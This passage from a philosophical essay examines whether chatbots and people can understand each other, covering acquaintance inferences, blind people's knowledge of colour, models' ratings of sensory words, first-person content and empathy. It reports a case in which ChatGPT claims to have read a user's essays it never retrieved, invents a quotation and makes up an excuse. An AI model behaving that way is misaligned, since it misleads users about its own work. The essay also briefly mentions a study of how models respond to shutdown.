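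These theories differ on what is wrong when a chatbot that has never eaten anything calls a dish delicious. On the first explanation, it claims knowledge it can't have, while on Ninan's current view, it expresses a liking it doesn't have. But all of these requirements apply to the speaker, and none of them implies that a listener has to taste the dish to understand the statement.

### ChatGPT's "stunning piece"

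Amanda Guinzburg's 2025 conversation with ChatGPT about which essays to send to a literary agent is a clear case of a false acquaintance inference. She asked how it would know which essays were strongest, and it answered that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She then sent a link to the first essay. ChatGPT hadn't retrieved the text, but it called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its "unflinching emotional clarity".

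As the praise continued, Guinzburg became suspicious because ChatGPT hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram in its response to one essay. It then claimed to have read every word and quoted a line about Instagram that she hadn't written. When she pointed this out, it said the website Substack had blocked access and implied that it had read her essays on another site, Medium. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read those either.

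Stone and Stojnić point out that "stunning" and "beautifully restrained", two of ChatGPT's compliments, would normally express the speaker's own judgment. Such a judgment requires acquaintance with the essay and some aesthetic sensibility. ChatGPT was not acquainted with the essay in this case, and they think it never has the sensibility.

A model can easily become acquainted with an essay by retrieving it, because an essay consists of text and can be included whole in the model's input, unlike a bowl of soup. Whether the model could then judge the essay is more controversial. Stone and Stojnić don't believe that its calculations amount to a genuine aesthetic judgment, but they say little about why. Someone who accepts the functional account of belief might count a state of the model as a judgment if reading the essay caused it, it differed for good and bad essays, and it guided the model's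 advice.

A chatbot that writes "The laksa there is delicious" may not mislead anyone, because users know that it doesn't eat and can take it to be passing on diners' opinions, like the person reporting on Sue's holiday. But Guinzburg had no reason to interpret "stunning" this way, because nobody had mentioned any other reader's opinion and ChatGPT had promised to read the essays itself.

Stone and Stojnić also observe that AI researchers usually assess a chatbot's honesty by checking its facts. Fact-checkers don't assess opinions, so "It's a stunning piece" passes. But by the acquaintance inference, the remark also implies that the chatbot has read the essay, and a record of the system's activity should show whether it opened it.

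### What blind people know about colour and appearance

A listener can understand the praise without having read Guinzburg's essay, but most listeners have read something they found stunning. It is harder to say how much someone can understand without any experience of the relevant kind. On Nagel's argument, such a person can't fully conceive of what the experience is like. People blind from birth have never experienced sight, and researchers have studied what they know about it.

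*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that, anecdotally, blind people talk just like sighted people and show no sign of lacking concepts. They also use visual words freely. When a 2009 competition in Paris asked visually impaired adults to write about non-visual experiences, their texts were still full of visual words, according to *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*. Researchers once worried that such words were empty for blind speakers, but the paper rejects this because sighted people also learn a great deal indirectly and can understand "dragon" without having seen one.

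Colour is a good test because people can't feel or hear it. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, studied associations such as red with hot and blue with cold. Some of these have an obvious source in vision, such as the sight of glowing embers, but many people born blind make very similar associations. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, asked 64 red-green colour-blind men and 66 other men to match 12 colours with 20 emotions. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 when the men read the colour names and at 0.80 when they saw colour patches. This is a weaker test, because colour-blind men can see, but it fits Frege's claim that he and his colour-blind companion could talk about the same red strawberry.

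Blind people may know a fact about colour without using it as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables. But when the researchers asked the participants to sort them into groups, the participants didn't use colour.

The differences are clearest for animals. The same paper describes work by Kim and colleagues, who found that blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. One possible reason is that people often mention how big elephants are but rarely compare bears with cows.

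*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compares blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar pairs of words are. The squared correlation between the two groups' judgments, which would be 1 if they correlated perfectly, was 0.87 for verbs describing actions of the mouth, 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Blind people also agreed with one another about animals less than sighted people did. For birds, the average correlation between individuals' judgments was 0.19 among blind people and 0.44 among sighted people. So blind people seem to have varied ideas of how birds resemble each other, rather than one shared idea that differs from sighted people's. Each may have picked up different details from what other people happened to say.

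Gestures show a similar difference. In the preregistered study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people conveyed words silently with their hands. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big or fixed to handle, but not for objects they could handle. For a banana, people in both groups might mime peeling it, but sighted people were more likely to then mime eating it or trace its shape in the air.

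### Why a language model is not like a blind person

These results show that people can learn a lot about appearance without seeing, but touch and hearing may have helped them. Someone who can't see a banana can still hold and peel one. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* separates out properties such as size and shape, which people usually learn by sight but can also learn through other senses. A text-only model can't learn them through any sense.

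Other senses can't teach anyone that bananas are yellow, so blind people must learn the colours of things from what others tell them. There is also some evidence that they rely more on patterns in language in general than sighted people do. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reanalysed a word recognition experiment with blind and sighted participants. Having many neighbours, meaning other words that occur in similar contexts, sped up recognition of a word more for the blind participants. Language models also learn from such patterns, so this is the strongest part of the comparison between them and blind people.

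Even with colour, though, blind people have more to build on than a text-only model does. A blind woman who learns that red is a hot colour already knows what heat feels like. She can think of sight as a sense that, like hearing, detects distant things. She can also ask her sister whether two shirts clash and later find out whether the advice was good. A text-only model may have no experience of heat to connect with red, and it can't ask anyone a question during training. But it learns from far more text than any person could read. A person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, according to an estimate cited in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Blind people's success therefore doesn't show that a model can succeed from text alone, so researchers have to test the models themselves.

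### Models' ratings of sensory words

Xu and colleagues ran such a test on about 4,442 words, using four models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models rated each word on scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or how exciting a word is, didn't mention a particular sense. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, such as smelling a flower. Five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

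People don't agree perfectly on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using the similarity between two people's ratings as a benchmark. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model fell short of this benchmark.

| Model | Trained on images? | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
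| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or that people may seldom describe their movements in words, which would explain the result without making a body necessary.

Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But these models also differ in other ways, and companies publish little about how they train them. Training on images also can't easily explain why GPT-4 was much closer to people than GPT-3.5 on the scale for taste, which has almost no relation to vision in the human ratings.

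An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), lists taste among the senses on which GPT-4 resembled people as closely as they resemble each other. GPT-4 has never eaten anything, but it could predict how strongly people associate a word with taste without knowing what any food tastes like. A good score is therefore evidence of knowledge about human experience, but the ratings can't measure whether a model knows what the experience is like. A bad score doesn't prove that a model needs a body, either. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes later work by Wu and colleagues in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance without giving them any new senses.

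In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), a commentary on Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi ask how much sensory information language already contains. They suggest testing whether models of sound or smell predict human judgments better than models of language and vision alone. For colour, at least, language and images together provide much of this information. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly people associate colours with concepts correlated strongly with people's own ratings.

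Models also differ from people when nobody tells them which properties to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 models. A person asked about freedom, for example, might mention open space or a feeling of relief. The study found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. It also found features related to the senses, internal feelings and social life inside Gemma models.

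The Gemma models, at least, may therefore have some of this information without bringing it up as people do. This partly resembles the blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort by colour. In both cases, someone who asked only direct questions could overestimate how alike the two ways of thinking are.

### Understanding "The soup is tasty"

In the conversation about Sardinia, a listener can work out that "delicious" is about Sue's taste because the speakers are discussing her holiday. Neither a chatbot nor a human needs to have eaten seafood to understand this.

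Tracking the speaker's attitude also involves the acquaintance inference, which is the inference that a speaker has experienced what they describe. Someone who says "The laksa is delicious" has probably eaten it and may order it again. Someone who says "The laksa is said to be delicious" may be about to try it for the first time, and could still be disappointed. The wording shows the difference, so a system could learn it from text. Text is a less reliable guide to details that people rarely put into words, like the relative sizes of bears and cows. The studies of blind people and of models both suggest that a listener without the relevant experience will get the broad outline right but make more mistakes about such details.

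Predicting who will enjoy a soup is different from thinking "This is tasty", because a diner who thinks that is enjoying a taste. A text-only model can't enjoy soup this way, however accurate its predictions are. A person born blind can't enjoy the colours of a painting either, but she may find a symphony stunning, so she knows from her own experience what it is like to be stunned. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be its response to an essay it has read, but that response could include enjoyment only if the model has experiences at all.

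## Can humans and AI systems understand each other without sharing the same thoughts?

When John says "I am hungry", Mary can understand him without being hungry. In *The Problem of De Se Attitudes*, Feit and Capone (2013) describe such an assertion, and the belief it expresses, as irreducibly about the way the speaker himself is. On Lewis's account, John ascribes the property of being hungry to himself, so the content of his belief is the set of centred worlds whose centre is hungry. This makes it hard to say what Mary learns. If she trusts John and adopts the content of his belief, she comes to believe that she is hungry, when she should have learned that John is.

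The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised this problem for Lewis's theory in 1981. In *Centered Communication*, Weber traces it to what he calls the FedEx model of communication, in which the speaker packs a belief into a sentence and the listener unpacks the same belief. The model works well for "Electrons exist". But if Lewis is right about the contents of beliefs, the model implies that someone who says "I have Groat's disease" has communicated successfully when the listener concludes that she herself has the disease.

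### Four accounts of what Mary learns

Stalnaker avoids the problem by using only ordinary propositions, for beliefs as well as assertions. In his model of conversation, John and Mary share a set of possible worlds that they haven't yet ruled out. When Mary accepts that John is hungry, they drop the worlds where he isn't.

If Mary hears the sentence in the dark and can't tell whether John or Peter is speaking, she doesn't know which proposition it expresses. But she can still check, for each possible world, whether the sentence would be true if said there. Suppose she knows that exactly one of the two men is hungry.

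| World | Speaker | Who is hungry | What "I am hungry" says there | True there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | John | John | John is hungry | Yes |
| w₂ | John | Peter | John is hungry | No |
| w₃ | Peter | John | Peter is hungry | No |
| w₄ | Peter | Peter | Peter is hungry | Yes |

If she trusts the speaker, she keeps w₁ and w₄, so she learns that whoever spoke is hungry. Philosophers call this procedure diagonalization. According to the theory behind it, what a speaker asserts is the information listeners can recover by assuming the speaker told the truth. Kirk-Giannini, in *Do Not Diagonalize*, calls the theory influential but argues against it. Stalnaker must also reject Lewis's story of the two gods, because he denies that someone could know every fact about the world and still not know who they are.

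Andy Egan and Sarah Moss keep Lewis's account of belief but deny that people can put every belief into words. On their view, when John says "I am hungry," he expresses only the ordinary proposition that John is hungry, and Mary comes to believe the same proposition. Egan makes an exception for self-locating contents that one person can pass to another without trouble. "It is noon" might be an example when both people are in the same room.

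Weber objects that the speaker may not have the ordinary belief that his words supposedly express. *Why my I is your you* uses the example of Lingens, an amnesiac in the Stanford library who wants to tell someone that he is lost. He can sincerely say "I am lost", but he doesn't know that he is Lingens, so he has no belief that Lingens is lost.

Ninan and Torre make the content longer. For Ninan, a conversation comes with a fixed list of its participants, such as ⟨John, Mary⟩, and the content of a sentence is a set of triples ⟨w, x, y⟩, where x always stands for John and y for Mary:

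- John says "I am hungry": all ⟨w, x, y⟩ where x is hungry in w
- John says "You are hungry": all ⟨w, x, y⟩ where y is hungry in w
- Mary says "I am hungry": all ⟨w, x, y⟩ where y is hungry in w

John and Mary can now accept the same content without both feeling hungry. For John, the first line is a belief about himself, and for Mary, it is a belief about the person talking to her. Weber thinks this account has a serious drawback, because it gives each person their own basic relation of believing.

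In Weber's own account, the recentering model, the listener acquires a different content from the one the speaker expresses. Mary knows that "I am hungry" is true of hungry people, and she trusts the speaker, so she concludes that the speaker is hungry. She also knows that the speaker is sitting opposite her, so she concludes that the person opposite her is hungry. He doesn't claim that people go through these steps consciously.

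| Account | What John expresses | What Mary comes to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | John is hungry | The same |
| Egan and Moss | John is hungry, although his own belief is self-locating | The same |
| Ninan | x is hungry | The same content, but as a belief about the person talking to her |
| Weber | The property of being hungry | The person opposite me is hungry |

On all of these accounts, Mary can understand John without sharing his first-person thought, so a chatbot doesn't necessarily misunderstand him just because it can't have that thought.

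Weber's listener does need some relation to the speaker, though it can be vague. Suppose two people are crossing a minefield in fog and one calls out "There is a mine over here". The other can't see where he is, but she can hear that he is close, so she learns that there is a mine near her. A listener who knows nothing else about a speaker can still think of him as whoever produced the words she is hearing. Lewis's gods lack even this relation, because they don't perceive the world from any particular place. If someone announced "You live on the tallest mountain", neither god would know whether the announcement was for him. A chatbot is better off than the gods, because the user's message arrives as its input and it can treat "you" as whoever is supposed to answer.

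### Bridging and integration

John and Mary have the same kinds of thoughts about different people, but Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider AI systems whose contents people might lack altogether. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It finds a factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. If no human word or description picks out this factor, nobody can translate the system's output.

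Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives to translation. One is **bridging**, which means finding a content of our own that can do a similar job to the system's. Our content might resemble the system's or capture part of it, as a description captures part of what a painting shows. In other cases, people need a rule for getting from one kind of content to the other. For instance, a listener who deals only in statements can treat a shout of "Ouch!" as "I am in pain".

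They use Lewis's theory as another test case. A person who has only ordinary propositions can't adopt a content that is a property. But when A ascribes the property P to herself, she is right exactly when A has P, which gives a rule in each direction:

- "A self-ascribes P" becomes "A is P"
- "φ" becomes the property of living in a world where φ

Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*", with an asterisk, because the two sides end up with related contents instead of the same one.

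In Perry's supermarket example, the first rule turns his new belief that he himself is the messy shopper into "Perry is making a mess", which leaves out his recognition that the shopper is him. Someone who has only this version, like someone who has only the shop assistant's notebook, can't predict from it that Perry will stop.

One can avoid this loss by recording the left side of the rule as well as the right. English already allows this. In Feit and Capone's example, Jones says "Smith believes that she herself is hungry", which attributes a first-person belief to Smith without requiring Jones to have one about his own hunger.

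How much the loss matters depends on what the listener wants to do. An engineer dealing with the agent that was filling its own disk can repair the server if she knows only that process 4127 is responsible. To predict whether the agent will stop by itself, or to advise it, she has to know whether it has registered that it is process 4127. If it hasn't, repeating that 4127 is at fault will only give it more to write about, but "You are process 4127" might help. Mary can offer John a sandwich if she knows only that he is hungry, but to sympathize by imagining how he feels, she has to draw on her own experience of hunger, which no rule for converting contents can supply.

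Cappelen and Dever's other alternative is **integration**, in which people learn to use the system's contents themselves. Suppose the system flashes a red light whenever it detects the mysterious factor. People could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "having the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but doesn't achieve much, just as someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean and still have no idea what those words mean.

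Integration proper would make "gloobish" mean the feature itself, perhaps because people defer to the system as patients defer to doctors about the names of diseases. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure this would work. Deferring to someone may involve thinking she knows more, and an AI system may not know anything. If words get their meaning from causal contact with other users, people might acquire the system's contents by working with it long enough. But if meaning depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness, the system may be unable to take part in them.

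Integration helps little with "I". A person already knows the rule for the word, and if she follows it exactly as a chatbot does, she refers to herself. She can learn everything about how the chatbot uses "I" without having a thought about being a chatbot.

### How far languages can differ

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes three kinds of unfamiliar language in Cappelen and Dever's discussion. The mildest has strange predicates, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed by then. A stranger kind builds its sentences from parts that no human language has, rather than from names and predicates. The third kind has no true or false sentences, only something like instructions for changing probabilities. Eklund calls only the second and third kinds "alien", because English can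 add "grue" without changing its structure.

He thinks alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't. But he also shows that a language can look more alien than it is. "Socrates Plato" is not an English sentence, but it would mean "Socrates is Plato" in a language where putting two names together indicates that they name the same person.

Conversely, if language models process words very differently from people, their sentences might look like English but have a different structure underneath. Eklund finds this very uncertain, since a general learning system could surely learn English's actual structure. He takes more seriously the possibility that AI systems would develop their own alien language. But a language that machines invent needn't be alien. Wu and Xiao's agents developed their own code, and it carried information about a number that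 was 0, 1 or 2, which is easy to express in English.

A chatbot can also describe its position in ordinary language. "Another machine may write my next reply" is a strange thing to say about oneself, but people can understand it.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. If angels use the word "flurg", a person can say "Let F refer to whatever the angels call 'flurg'". Eklund had already objected, in a 2024 book, that F wouldn't represent the thing in the same way. Similarly, someone could let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise, but the letter wouldn't show that the fact involves a man and a property, as the sentence does. Richardson answers that it could, if we stipulate that the crossbar stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for wisdom. He thinks people could in principle copy the structure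 of the angels' words too, but accepts that this might be impossible in practice because nobody would know what structure to copy.

According to Richardson, the difference between people and angels lies in how they understand language. A listener understands an utterance indirectly if she knows what it means, and directly if she believes or entertains its content as soon as she hears it. Humans could understand the angels' language indirectly, but they might lack the mental abilities needed to understand it directly.

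By this standard, a user who knows that a chatbot's "I" refers to the current thread understands the word indirectly. She can't directly take up the thread's thought about itself, if it has one. But if Weber is right, Mary can't directly take up John's thought either, because she would then think that she herself was hungry. Mary still has an advantage over the chatbot's user, because she has often had thoughts of the same kind as John's.

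### Whether people can empathise with a chatbot

Currie (2026) argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that people can't take up a chatbot's point of view because it doesn't have one. She mainly discusses GPT-4o, and tries to show that people can't empathize with it on any of the usual accounts of empathy.

If empathy means feeling something like what another person feels, ChatGPT can't empathize because it has no emotions. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a less emotional account, in which empathy requires understanding what someone values in the particular way she values it. Currie imagines Sarah, an environmental activist in California who must choose between staying with her local group and going away to study law. Understanding her dilemma requires seeing what these neighbours and this stretch of coast mean to her, not just knowing that she values community and education. According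 to Currie, nothing matters to ChatGPT in this or any other way.

Finally, empathy may mean understanding another's beliefs, and Currie thinks ChatGPT has none. It may answer a question the same way every time, but she thinks a belief has to show up in more than that. She follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says a person who really believes women are as intelligent as men won't be surprised when a woman says something intelligent.

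The best reply to Currie starts from her own remark that readers can empathise with characters in novels, whose goals they imagine from the traits the author gave them. These characters have emotions, values and beliefs only in the story. If that is enough for empathy, a user should be able to empathise with the character a chatbot plays, even if there is no real mind behind it.

Currie could answer that an author settles what a character is like, whereas a chatbot may describe its character differently if the user asks again. This is not much of a worry with the ordinary assistant, which seems to be a fairly stable character. Still, Currie values empathy partly because it helps us meet others' needs, and a reader who weeps for Anna Karenina can't help her. Empathy with a chatbot's character might likewise be genuine without helping anyone.

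Some of Currie's claims about the technology are also questionable. She says that ChatGPT only follows statistical connections between words, but researchers have found internal states in other models that represent a planned rhyme or the writer of a message. She also allows that things would be different if a system could query the world on its own to pursue a goal. The models that checked a clock without being told to did something like this, although the goal was the user's. Cappelen and Dever, who aren't discussing empathy, suggest treating human knowledge as one instance of a more general kind of state that tracks evidence. A system that checks the time might have another state of this kind, and people could take it into account even if they hesitated to call it a belief.

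Empathy can also mislead. Someone who imagines being a model that is about to be shut down will probably think of dying and expect the model to resist. But the models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with their weights usually approved a shutdown if an identical copy would continue the work. A person would have predicted this better by asking what the models had learned to count as themselves than by imagining her own death.

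### What people need to know about a chatbot's position

A user who reads "I", "now" or "earlier" in a chatbot's reply has to work out how she is related to whatever wrote it. Weber's fallback description, "whoever produced these words", is less helpful here than in the fog example. Weber says it needs refining for words that have no single author, and a chatbot's reply has several possible authors.

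To understand a chatbot's "I", a user mostly needs to know what information the system keeps. When a chatbot writes "I'll remember that", the information may remain available until the conversation ends. Whether it will be available in a new conversation depends on whether the service stores notes about its users, which the user can't tell from the word "I".

To interpret "now" in the chatbot's sentence about the closed museum, the user needs to know both when the chatbot replied and how old its information is. If the chatbot has just looked the information up, she can read "now" as she would in a message from a friend.

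When a chatbot writes "as you said earlier", the user's remark may be a minute or a month old. People usually have some sense of which. A model that receives no timestamps has only the order of the messages to go by, so "earlier" can mean little more to it than "further up in the conversation".

A user can know all this without imagining what it is like to be a thread. Engineers who receive "All systems are working now" from a spacecraft near Mars know the report is several minutes old and allow for the delay without adopting the spacecraft's point of view.

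Mistakes happen when one side assumes the other's position is like its own. Suppose a user writes "I've just put the bread in, and it needs forty minutes". Forty minutes later she asks "Should I take it out now?" The chatbot has no clock and sees two consecutive messages, so it answers "Not yet, you've only just put it in". A timestamp on each message would have let it answer correctly.

The user can make the opposite mistake. On Monday she tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts. On Friday she opens a new conversation, pastes in a bakery's menu and asks "Which of these can I eat?" She assumes she is talking to the same listener she told on Monday, as she would be with a friend. But this service carries nothing over between conversations, so the chatbot recommends the almond cake.
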